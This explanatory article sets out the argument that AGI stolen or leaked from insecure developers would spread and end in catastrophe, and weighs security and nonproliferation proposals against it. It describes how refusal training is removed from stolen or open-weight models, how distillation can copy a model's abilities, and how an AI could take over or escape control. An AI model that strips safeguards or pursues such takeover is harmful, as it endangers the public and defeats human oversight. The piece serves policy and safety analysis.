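# Catastrophe from the spread of AGI held by several insecure companies

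## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build such systems, as Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, and more than one of them may succeed at about the same time. Some researchers think this would be dangerous even if every company meant well, because a company that can build AGI may still be unable to protect it from a determined thief. They argue that the technology would be stolen, pass from one holder to another, and reach someone who uses it to cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on a scale from millions of deaths to human extinction.

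The argument has five links, and if any one of them fails, catastrophe does not come by this route.

1. Several developers (companies or state projects that train the most capable AI systems) hold AGI.
2. At least one of them loses it, through theft or a leak.
3. It spreads beyond whoever took it first.
4. Some holder misuses it or runs it recklessly.
5. Defences fail to contain the harm.

Several developers can come to hold AGI without any attack if they are close to one another in ability. Their number matters because a thief who cannot get into the best-guarded company can try the others.

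An attacker can steal AGI from a developer only by defeating its security. The attacker could be a rival state that wants to catch up, a criminal group that wants something to sell, or an employee with a grievance, and none of them needs to want anyone dead. AGI could also leak without an attacker. No theft or leak is needed if a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Barnett and Scher expect developers to release highly capable open-weight models if governments continue to regulate lightly.

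An intelligence service that has stolen an AGI has good reason to keep it and may well have no motive to share it. Proliferation, or spread, therefore requires that the service sell the AGI, give it away or guard it badly enough for others to steal it, or that several thieves each rob a developer independently. In a September 2021 chat discussion later published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined intelligence agencies stealing copies from one another, and the French service giving its copy to three French companies. He based the French example on hearsay, so it illustrates a possible motive but isn't evidence of how often services act on it. Proliferation counts as "wide" once it reaches groups that no government can deter or watch.

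The holder who does the damage needs hardware to run the system and enough "uplift" from it. Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they had before. The harm must then get past everyone trying to stop it, many of whom will have AGI too. Whether it does depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a technology makes it easier to do harm or to prevent it. A deliberate attacker can search for the weakest defence, and a system that someone has accidentally lost control of might do the same.

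States are the most capable of stealing AGI but have little reason to want a general catastrophe, while most of the people who might want one would struggle to steal it. Much of the argument therefore depends on AGI spreading from states to those people.

Experts disagree about how close the world is to several developers holding AGI. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. Inc. Russia reports that the proof has passed independent technical checks, though the Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet recognised it. Elon Musk took the proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that fully self-driving cars still do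 not exist. The argument is therefore partly a forecast, and such forecasts are changing. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

Part of the disagreement about AGI is over what the term means. METR's *AGI*, a short survey by an organisation that tests AI systems, lists definitions ranging from OpenAI's "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" to a threshold of $100 billion in profits. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman gave neither a definition nor a test when they claimed in September 2026 that AGI was here. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* uses a more modest standard, that a system be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with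 a computer, and concludes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it.

The argument does not depend heavily on whether a system is called AGI. LeCun's point about cars has little bearing on whether a copied model could help somebody build a weapon. A system could also meet every definition of AGI and still give an attacker little help if he lacked laboratory skill or materials.

### Model weights and safeguards

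A trained AI model is stored as a file containing a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, which are learned during training and determine what the system can do. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, singled out the weights for protection because they concentrate the processing power, data and research used to make them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but someone who copies the finished file gets the model without paying for its training.

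The thief still needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND considers this harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief may be able to infer it from them. He also needs computing power to run the model. In 2024 RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of use. An AGI could cost far more to run, and a group with few advanced chips might get little use from its copy.

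Apart from this, the copy is as good as the original. A computer that does the same arithmetic on the same numbers gets the same results, whoever owns it. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft and has no way to recall the copies. Size gives some protection, since the largest models take up terabytes and transferring that much data is easier to spot or block. A copy does go out of date, because the thief has the system as it stood on the day of the theft, without the staff who would have improved it.

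Developers try to prevent harmful use with safeguards, meaning refusal training, filters and monitoring. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's own servers, outside the model, so a thief who takes the weights leaves them behind. Refusal training shapes the weights and so travels with them, but whoever holds the weights can undo it with further training. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, similarly notes that people who run open-weight models on their own machines need not share any data with the developer. This helps protect privacy, at a hospital for example, but it also limits anyone's ability to notice misuse, and the developer has no user account to suspend.

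Thieves can steal algorithmic insights as well as model weights. These insights are the know-how that lets a developer train a better model with the same resources. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of loss. Stolen weights provide "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen insight has to be applied by someone with chips, data and engineers, but can then improve every model they train. A thief who lacks those resources can still sell the insight to someone who has them. Insights are also much harder to protect than weights. Experts consulted for the paper thought that some of the most valuable could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A developer can also lose part of a model's ability through distillation, in which someone trains another model on its outputs. Distillation can begin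 with ordinary access to the model, without a break-in.

### RAND's scales for attackers and defences

Whether a company is insecure depends on who is attacking it, so RAND drew up two matching scales. Operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) ranks attackers by the people, time, money and infrastructure they can put into a single operation. Security level (SL1 to SL5) ranks a developer's protection of its model weights by the attackers it should stop.

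| Security level | Attacker it should stop | What that attacker can put into one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic attempts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer means but real access |
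| SL4 | OC4: leading cyber-capable institutions, in their standard operations | About 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with the resources of a state |
| SL5 | OC5: the most capable states, in their top-priority operations | About 1,000 specialists, years of work, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades |

The table's assurances are weaker for the highest security levels. An SL4 system can likely thwart "most" standard state operations, but RAND estimates that a top cyber power can mount more than 100 of those a year, so a state that keeps trying could still steal an SL4 developer's weights. The description of SL5 is only that one could plausibly claim the system would stop most top-priority operations. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

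RAND's experts also disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A statement such as "this company is at SL4" is therefore more reliable as a description of the measures taken than as a prediction of which attackers they will keep out.

RAND ranks attackers by capability, regardless of motive, so it puts well-resourced terrorist organisations at OC3 with disgruntled employees and industrial spies. If a developer's protection falls short of SL3, a group that wants mass harm might steal the model weights directly, without waiting for a state to steal them and then lose them.

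### Malicious misuse and reckless use

Malicious misuse is use by someone who wants mass harm, while reckless use is use by someone who wants profit, power or safety and runs the system beyond what they can control. Barnett and Scher put both under misuse by "malicious or incautious actors", and treat loss of control, in which an AI system disempowers humanity in pursuit of its own goals, as a separate danger. The two dangers can overlap, since a holder who removes the limits from a system that then escapes has both misused it and lost control of it. METR sorts the risks of AGI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and would presumably count the same event as a malfunction, since nobody intended it.

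People don't have to be unusually malicious to build AGI recklessly. In the MIRI discussion, an anonymous participant suggested that nobody except maniacs wants an AGI whose goals conflict with human interests, so people who might build one could be won over by offering them the benefits of a safe AGI. Yudkowsky answered that many people already in the field would gladly build an unsafe AGI because they think it would be exciting or profitable and do not expect it to destroy the world. He also doubted that anyone could build a safe and sufficiently powerful AGI in time to make the offer.

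Fear is another motive, including for governments. Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2017) imagines a period of at least a year in which developers have AGI but cannot yet align it (make it reliably pursue the goals they intend) well enough to use it to stop others from causing disaster. During that period, anyone with the code could remove the AGI's safety limits and run it at full power. Yudkowsky thought that if several states got the code, at least one government would probably misjudge the danger, and each would fear what the others were about to do.

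The reckless version of the argument requires AGI to be hard to control, but it requires only a handful of holders, all of which could be governments or large firms. The malicious version requires AGI to reach someone who wants to cause mass harm, which will often take wide proliferation, and to obey that person. Better methods of controlling AI systems would reduce the reckless danger but not the malicious one. They could make the malicious danger worse, because a system that reliably follows instructions would also follow those of someone who stole it.

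### Three meanings of "default"

Some writers hold that the proliferation of AGI leads to catastrophe "by default". This can mean that catastrophe follows if nobody intervenes, that it is the most probable outcome given the interventions people are likely to make, or that it is the case to plan for even if it is unlikely.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 80% if governments do nothing and 10% if they act, and that they are equally likely to do either. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. Catastrophe is therefore the likely outcome without intervention, but slightly less likely than not overall. Even if the overall chance were only 5%, planning for catastrophe would still make sense given the stakes, provided that the precautions did not create worse dangers.

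Barnett and Scher mostly use "default" to mean what happens without intervention. They write that the "default trajectory" of AI development has a high likelihood of catastrophe, but they include war, authoritarian rule and loss of control in that as well as misuse. They rate the risk of misuse as high under light regulation and low in the three other scenarios they consider: an international halt, a single American project, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's work. Their claim about misuse therefore depends on what governments do. They make a stronger claim about loss of control, which they call the default outcome of building superintelligence soon.

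Yudkowsky's year of danger is part of his "mainline-probability scenario", meaning the course of events he thinks most likely. A critic who disputes it only has to show that governments or companies will probably act in time and that their action will probably work. That reply would not answer a purely conditional claim.

Security engineers are used to the planning sense. RAND advises that a developer at SL3 must assume that attackers have access or abilities the developer did not expect. This is a rule for designing defences, and a company can follow it without believing that an intruder is probably already inside.

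## The case that spread leads to catastrophe by default

Writers who expect the spread of AGI to end in catastrophe disagree about why. Yudkowsky thinks nobody will know how to control the first AGI, so a single careless holder could destroy the world with it. Barnett and Scher share that fear and also worry that terrorists and hostile states could use AGI to make weapons. Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, assumes developers have solved the control problem and still expects disaster, because somebody would order an obedient AGI to attack.

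### A leak during the dangerous year

Yudkowsky wrote his 2017 document for a researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would look like. MIRI's staff never produced a revision they were happy with, according to his colleague Rob Bensinger, and in 2022 they published Yudkowsky's draft almost unedited. Its argument rests on a difference between what it takes to protect the world with AGI and what it takes to destroy it.

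In Yudkowsky's scenario, the year of danger is the time the first project would need to make its AGI safe enough to protect the world. During that year, the project would limit what its system could do and choose designs that people can understand over more capable ones. In his view, a thief who stole the system and removed its limits could destroy the world immediately, quite possibly without meaning to.

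The original project could not defend anyone against this, because its own AGI would still be restrained. Yudkowsky thought that no restrained system could withstand an unrestrained superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He therefore thought a leak to the public during that year would be automatically fatal. He was only slightly less certain about a leak limited to several intelligence agencies or commercial spies, which he gave "an extremely good chance" of destroying the world. Leaked ideas alone might be enough, since he guessed that someone with a careful project's key insights could build an uncontrollable AGI with a tenth of the labour.

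Yudkowsky graded projects on their security. A project with "token" security stops strangers from wandering through the building. One with "improving" security encrypts its files and has staff sign confidentiality agreements, so that an amateur could not steal the work. If security is "adequate", a major government could not take the code unnoticed without a special effort. Such a project screens its staff as a government would for secret work, and runs the AGI in a guarded server room with no outside connection. "Excellent" security is military-grade, but Yudkowsky doubted that a project should seek it, because he did not trust the organisations able to provide it to use AGI well.

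His "adequate" grade is close to RAND's SL4, which should stop most of a leading state's standard operations but not its top-priority ones. By his reasoning, an adequate project would avoid theft that year only if no major government made stealing from it a top priority. He also thought that a merged project is only as secure as the weaker of the two that formed it. Companies that tried to end a race by pooling their work could therefore make theft easier.

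### From the first developer to the fourth

In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky expected DeepMind to build AGI first. Unless China, France or someone else immediately stole the code and ran it with higher limits, he thought another developer would have AGI about a year later. If that developer were Anthropic, he could imagine it also holding back. But after two years, AGI would start to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, home hobbyists and intelligence agencies, and he did not see how the world could survive beyond that point. Elsewhere in the chat, he estimated that it would take between three months and two years for somebody else to build AGI and kill everyone.

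Much of this spread would happen without theft. Yudkowsky complained that AI researchers earn status and salaries by publishing, which helps everyone else catch up. A laboratory that stopped publishing only in the last months before AGI would already have given away almost everything a rival needed, and the rival might be three months behind. He also didn't think a company could keep a secret that 150 employees knew. He expected some of them to talk over a beer, and people of doubtful loyalty to copy the files once a crisis was visible.

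In his example of the intelligence agencies, China and Russia sensibly decide not to run their stolen copies, but everyone dies because France has passed its copy on. He also said, more generally, that even if the first three holders restrain themselves, "the 4th party will go for it". The number four is only illustrative. If one reckless holder is enough, the world's safety depends on the least careful of them, and every new holder might be less careful than the last. Expecting this, the original developer might also recklessly rush to use its AGI before an arms race began.

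Yudkowsky was more hopeful about the first few holders of AGI than about later ones. He thought some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He also suggested that security officials might persuade their foreign counterparts that running stolen AGI code is as bad as launching a full nuclear attack. But he expected such efforts to gain a couple of years at best, which would help only if researchers used the time to solve alignment.

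The participant who objected that nobody wants an unaligned AGI also restated the dispute in terms of time. In this version, the nearest competitor is less than two years behind, and making a working AGI safe takes longer than that, so a careless competitor can act before any protection exists. The participant asked why the leaders could not use that time to convince the competitor that it would regret acting carelessly. Yudkowsky replied that many developers do not expect AGI to end the world. That is a mistaken belief, which people can correct, and a serious accident that fell short of catastrophe might change many minds. For his argument to hold, at least one holder of AGI must keep that belief until it is too late, which becomes easier to imagine as the number of holders grows.

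A reader of the published transcript disputed a different assumption, that one holder's AGI could defeat everybody else. The reader argued that Russia has thousands of geniuses and many weapons but probably couldn't take over the world if it tried, because other countries would intervene, and that rival AGIs could keep watch on one another. Another reader attributed Yudkowsky's confidence to the idea that the first AGI to become radically superhuman would be the only one with advanced molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule. A further reply cited the Spanish conquistadors, who fought among themselves but still subdued populations at least a thousand times their own number, largely by recruiting local allies. The first reader answered that one side was far ahead because the two had developed in isolation, and that such a lead is harder to get today.

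This disagreement matters more than the exact timetable. If an unrestrained AGI could quickly get far ahead of all the others, one reckless holder would be enough to cause a catastrophe, as Yudkowsky claims. Otherwise, the world might survive several.

### Light regulation and open release

Barnett and Scher reach a similar conclusion about their "Light-Touch" scenario, in which the US government lets companies run AI development, though it may help them with security or require certain measures. MIRI's *Summary* of their work still described this as similar to the situation in April 2026. Barnett and Scher predict that companies in this scenario will develop advanced AI before they can secure it against states, that US adversaries will steal it, and that an intense race will follow.

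*Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives some grounds for expecting developers to release highly capable models openly. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in early 2024 that his company would build AGI and open-source it, and representatives of the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a similar aim in 2025. Companies can abandon such plans as their models become more dangerous or more valuable, so these statements are weak evidence of what they will do with AGI. There is better evidence that safeguards can be removed from openly released models. Users produced "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama models soon after each release, and removing the safeguards from Llama 2 cost about $200 in server fees.

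Barnett and Scher rate four scenarios on four dangers. "Lock-in" here means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | High | High | Middling | Middling |
| Single American project | High | Low | High | High |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Middling | Low | High | Middling |
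| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Middling |

These ratings are judgements based on a general description of each scenario, not calculations. War is rated less likely under Light-Touch than under an American national project because the United States gives China fewer signs that it means to dominate it. Misuse is rated more likely because AGI eventually reaches terrorists, and threats of retaliation do not deter people who are willing to die. Defenders would then have to block every kind of weapon, and Barnett and Scher doubt that "defensive acceleration", a push to develop protective technology first, could achieve this.

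Their main worry depends little on spread, as the row for the American project shows. In that scenario the government keeps AGI away from others, and the risk of misuse falls to low, but the risk of losing control stays high. This fits their view that loss of control, not misuse, is the default outcome. Spread makes this danger worse mainly because every additional group able to do advanced AI research must also agree to any pause. AI Frontiers also ranks loss of control above misuse, treating terrorists with AGI as a serious threat but AGI that stops obeying anyone as a greater one.

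On this view of control, a single well-guarded company could cause the catastrophe by itself, so the chain from theft to misuse adds little to the case. Readers who reject the view are left with the part of the case about terrorists and hostile states.

Barnett and Scher also do not expect Light-Touch to last. They find it hard to imagine governments staying out of AI once it affects national security, so they rate the risk of misuse as high under a policy that they think governments will probably change. They can imagine the scenario ending well through American dominance, strong defences or an international agreement with verification. But they think all of these would require alignment to be fairly easy, and they know of no satisfactory plan for avoiding a major risk of extinction on the present course. The lack of a plan is a good reason for concern, but a weaker reason to think catastrophe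 is probable.

### Disaster after alignment is solved

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd expects AGIs to do what their owners tell them, partly because an obedient system seems easier to build than one with good values of its own, and partly because the people in charge of AGI projects like power. The owners of the first AGI could try a "pivotal act", a step that prevents anyone else from building one. But Herd thinks AI will improve gradually enough that an early AGI would have to rely on fairly conventional sabotage followed by elaborate monitoring. Since this could fail or lead to nuclear war, the owners might not dare to try.

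AGI would then spread to more holders, and each AGI could make itself more capable. Herd compares the result to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if nobody attacked. When people play such a game repeatedly, the fear of retaliation can keep the peace. Herd thinks the holders of AGI would play only once, because an AGI could improve itself in hiding and the first to strike would probably win. He expects decent people to hesitate to order a first strike, so the most vicious holder would strike first and either wipe out humanity or rule it permanently.

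The comparison fits less well for holders who would rather live in peace than rule the world. They gain nothing by attacking unless they expect someone else to attack, so peace could last as long as they trusted one another. Such trust would be hard even among five governments and seems hopeless among thousands of unknown holders.

A commenter found a contradiction in Herd's argument. The first attack can't win if a pivotal act is too difficult, because winning includes being able to stop everyone else, including new rivals. Herd accepted that the same abilities would serve both purposes, but replied that a pivotal act could be possible and still very bloody, so good people would put it off and leave it to someone worse.

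Herd also raised objections of his own. A few holders with similar values could act together to stop further spread, and their AGIs could monitor everyone else, though this would perhaps greatly reduce privacy. Nuclear deterrence has prevented disaster so far, but only among nine nuclear-armed states. After discussing the post with readers, he concluded that the world could survive a handful of superintelligences controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely. He also came to think that the first holders would see the danger and probably attempt a pivotal act before AGI spread, even at considerable risk. If he is right, wide spread is no longer the most likely outcome, and the danger comes instead from what the first holders do to prevent it.

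### Malice, recklessness and fear

Malice, recklessness and fear could each lead someone who holds AGI to cause a catastrophe. The rarer people who want mass harm are, the further AGI would have to spread before one of them is likely to hold it, and none of the writers above estimates how rare they are.

A few reckless holders of AGI could cause a catastrophe, and they need not be greedy or stupid. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take a step that affects the rest. If each acts on personal judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is good for the group, because it takes only one person who overestimates the benefits. Suppose five well-meaning governments have stolen an AGI that is unsafe to run, and each has an independent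 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one of them runs it.

A frightened government might run the system even if it has judged the danger correctly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals who can deploy AGI early at some risk of a catastrophe for everyone. Because the winner keeps the gains while the whole world shares the harm, under some conditions, which the paper calls the "suicide region", rivals race to deploy even though the expected result is a loss. In the model, rivals deploy earlier than would be best for everyone, and a greater risk of catastrophe widens that gap without stopping the race.

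*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Its model assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe, and if that catastrophe would be bad enough, a state may do better by pausing regardless of what its rival does. In one of its four cases, however, only the leading state pauses. The state that is behind continues because it sees a small chance to overtake and doesn't expect a loss of control to be bad enough to justify stopping. This case is particularly relevant to theft because a state that has just stolen an AGI will often be the one behind. The conclusions of both models depend on assumed payoffs, and neither model can establish how real governments would weigh defeat by a rival against a shared disaster.

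### The arithmetic of many holders

The calculation for the five governments works for any number of holders. If *N* holders decide independently and each acts with probability *q*, all of them refrain with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. For 1,000 holders who each have a 0.1% chance of acting, this is about 63%.

| Number of holders | *q* = 0.01% | *q* = 0.1% | *q* = 1% | *q* = 10% |
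|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 41% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When *q* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *q* multiplied by *N*. A million holders with a *q* of one in a million are about as dangerous as 1,000 holders with a *q* of one in a thousand. The formula covers both a few reckless governments (a small *N* and a large *q*) and many private holders who are almost all harmless.

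The 63% figure means little without a time period. If 0.1% is each holder's chance of acting before good defences exist, then 63% is the whole risk. If 0.1% is each holder's chance per year, the risk passes 86% by the end of the second year. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) adds time to the formula to study how long a civilisation lasts once many people have the means to end it. In its model, the chance of destruction reaches one half after about 0.7/(N × p) years, where N is the number of holders and p is each holder's yearly probability of acting.

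To estimate the number of potential holders, Sotos counted the people who had written at least five scientific publications on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting 3.8 years. In case knowledge is not enough without a lot of money, the paper repeats the calculation with 2,755 capable entities, which raises the figure to 251 years. Both results assume the yearly probability, so the calculation mainly shows how much the answer depends on the number of capable people.

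Sotos counted as holders only those who could carry out the whole task, and assumed that every attempt would succeed. This is too simple for AGI, since a holder may try to cause a catastrophe and fail. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, a holder with a 0.1% chance of trying has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk from 1,000 holders is then about 10%, if the successes are also independent.

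Real holders also differ in how likely they are to act, which raises the risk for a given average probability. If one of 1,000 holders is certain to act and the others never would, the average is still 0.1%, but the chance that somebody acts is 100%. Sotos points out that, under his model, a civilisation then has no time at all.

The formula overstates the risk when the same unknown fact affects every holder. Suppose there is an even chance that AGI is no real help to attackers, so that *q* is zero for everyone, and an even chance that *q* is 0.2%. The average is again 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 holders acts is only 43%. The largest uncertainties about AGI, such as whether anyone can control it and whether defences work, are of this kind. If there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, the risk cannot exceed 50%, even with a million holders.

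The total risk also depends on whether every holder gets a chance to act. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a contest between developers in two ways. In the first, each developer might cause a disaster independently, so five developers with a 10% risk each produce a total risk of 41%. In the second, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the total stays at 10% however many compete. The first model fits a world in which copies of AGI are spreading, and the second fits one in which the first AGI shuts out all the others.

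Finally, people react to failed attempts. *Safety Cases* (2024), which is about many AI systems working inside one company, calls the formula "naive" because the company may notice a failed attempt and tighten its controls on all the other systems. If the company catches every failure and its response prevents any further attempt, a catastrophe happens only if the first attempt succeeds, though having more systems still makes a first attempt more likely. Governments could also respond to a failed attack by people who hold AGI, for example by seizing chips or strengthening defences. But they could not recall the copies that others already held, and a government that saw a rival come close to success might decide to act before the rival tried again.

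## The case that security or fewer developers can stop the spread

Some people who accept that the spread of AGI would be dangerous think governments and companies can prevent it. Since a catastrophe of this kind normally starts when a developer loses its AGI, they propose making AGI harder to steal or having fewer developers to steal it from. Neither measure would make an uncontrollable AGI safe in the hands of the company that built it, so the case is most persuasive to people who worry mainly about thieves, terrorists and careless latecomers.

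### Algorithmic secrets before model weights

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for much tighter security in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He thought AGI might be three or four years away and complained that American companies were protecting it no better than an ordinary start-up protects its software.

He wanted to protect both model weights and algorithmic secrets (his term for algorithmic insights), but thought protecting the secrets was more urgent. Stealing GPT-4's weights would have done China little good without the method for making better models. Researchers were already developing the methods that would produce AGI, while the weights most worth stealing did not exist yet. Companies were running short of internet text to train on, and he expected the solution to that shortage to matter as much as the invention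 of large language models and to be impossible to take back once China had it.

Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 a year. At that rate, a rival who learned none of the new methods for four years would need 100 times as much computing power to keep up. He thought US export controls on chips raised Chinese companies' computing costs perhaps threefold. By these figures, leaking one year's secrets would cancel out the export controls. But the calculation assumes that rivals discover none of the methods themselves, and any they do discover would narrow the gap without theft.

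Work on protecting the weights also had to start early, because it would require new hardware and redesigned computer clusters. He most feared the theft of an AI that could do AI research. If China stole it, China could run many copies and catch up almost immediately, even from far behind. Both countries would then race through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, and neither would have time to make them safe.

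Yudkowsky doubted that a company could keep a secret known to 150 employees. Aschenbrenner is more hopeful because he thinks only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of any one breakthrough, and the company could vet and closely watch them. He points out that staff at some trading firms could give away their employer's whole advantage in an hour-long conversation, yet the firms keep their secrets. However, trading firms are rarely the top target of a foreign intelligence service, as he expects AI companies to be.

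Aschenbrenner also describes how the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed in 1940 not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite could be used in developing an atomic bomb. Without Fermi's results to check against, German scientists relied on a faulty measurement and chose heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner believes doomed their project. Secrecy worked against a rival that relied on published research, but less well against the Soviet Union, whose spies later obtained bomb designs from Los Alamos.

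Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in 2026, but a stolen idea may leave no public evidence, so outsiders can't easily tell whether he was right.

### How much security is enough

Aschenbrenner thought companies could begin by copying the precautions of secretive hedge funds. This might hold off ordinary industrial espionage while China was not yet making AGI its top priority. Later, developers would need data centres with no outside connection, guarded like military bases. Researchers would need security clearances and would work in rooms built to prevent eavesdropping. The computers that run finished models would need the same protection, because they also hold the weights.

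Aschenbrenner argued that only a government could provide the necessary security, partly because companies can't imprison people who leak secrets. A security expert told him that China could probably still steal AGI from a company that did everything it could, and that reducing the chance below 10% would take something close to a government project. This is one unnamed expert's guess, and Aschenbrenner admits that governments have been hacked too.

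In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, consider it implausible that companies could stop a superpower from stealing their model weights. They think trying would take years and force companies to remove their Chinese researchers, who make up at least a tenth of research staff at most American AI companies. Many of those researchers would then take their skills abroad. The three would settle for security that stops well-resourced terrorists and employees who want to leak weights for ideological reasons, roughly the attackers RAND places at OC3. They think publishing the weights of a model that can help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a superpower, because any terrorist could download them.

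Their plan for "nonproliferation" borrows from controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Anyone selling advanced AI chips would need a government licence naming the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where they were supposed to be. Software on each chip could estimate its location from signal delays and disable the chip if somebody had smuggled it. Such controls would help even after someone stole a model, because the thief would still need chips to run it. Governments could introduce licensing quickly through existing agencies, and the software would not require new chips. But as Barnett and Scher point out, better algorithms would let more of the world's existing hardware support dangerous AI work, so chip controls may become less effective over time.

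Hendrycks and his co-authors also propose that companies restrict access to model weights, and that governments share intelligence about threats and make it easier to vet employees. An international agreement would ban publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. For models that the public can use, companies would verify the identity of customers who wanted access to dangerous capabilities. Governments would test the safeguards and make developers partly liable if someone used a model to cause mass harm.

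This leaves a gap if a state steals the weights and then guards them badly, because terrorists would have to defeat only the state's security, not the developer's. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that rival powers will cooperate because terrorists threaten all of them, and they cite the help the United States gave Russia in securing uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet collapse. Inspectors can count chips much as they count uranium, but they can't count copies of stolen weights.

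In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo proposes that the United States prepare to reach Security Level 5 (SL5), which would protect AI even from the most capable states. Nevo, who helped write the RAND report that introduced the security levels, argues that companies will not reach SL5 by themselves, because they would bear only part of the harm from a theft and a company that spent heavily on security could fall behind one that didn't.

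The White House would coordinate the effort over two to three years. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and prove mathematically that it works as intended. Other agencies would fund tamper-resistant hardware, trace where components come from and help companies screen staff. Every three months, the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using the methods of a hostile state, including break-ins and previously unknown software flaws.

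The most expensive part is a set of government-owned data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo would start with small prototypes able to run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, a model found after training to be too dangerous for an ordinary data centre could also be moved to one of these prototypes, though that would be too late if someone had already copied it.

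| Proposal | Attackers to stop | Who acts | Main costs | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | All, including China at full effort | Companies first, then a government-run effort | Slower research and new, heavily guarded data centres | Secrets immediately; weights before AGI |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Terrorists and hostile insiders | Companies, export-control agencies and cooperating states | Inspections, chip tracking and legal liability | Licensing soon; better chip security as companies replace hardware |
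| Nevo | All, with SL5 available if needed | White House, security agencies and industry | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale facilities | Two to three years |

### Restricting access in June 2026

The US government has tried a cruder way of controlling who can use advanced AI. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, which quotes the order. In response, Anthropic turned off both models for all customers, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. The company said it could not block only foreign nationals at such short notice.

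Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from doing cybersecurity work. The letter did not explain the order, but Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way round the block. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another report that officials feared a China-linked group had used Mythos and might distil it. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

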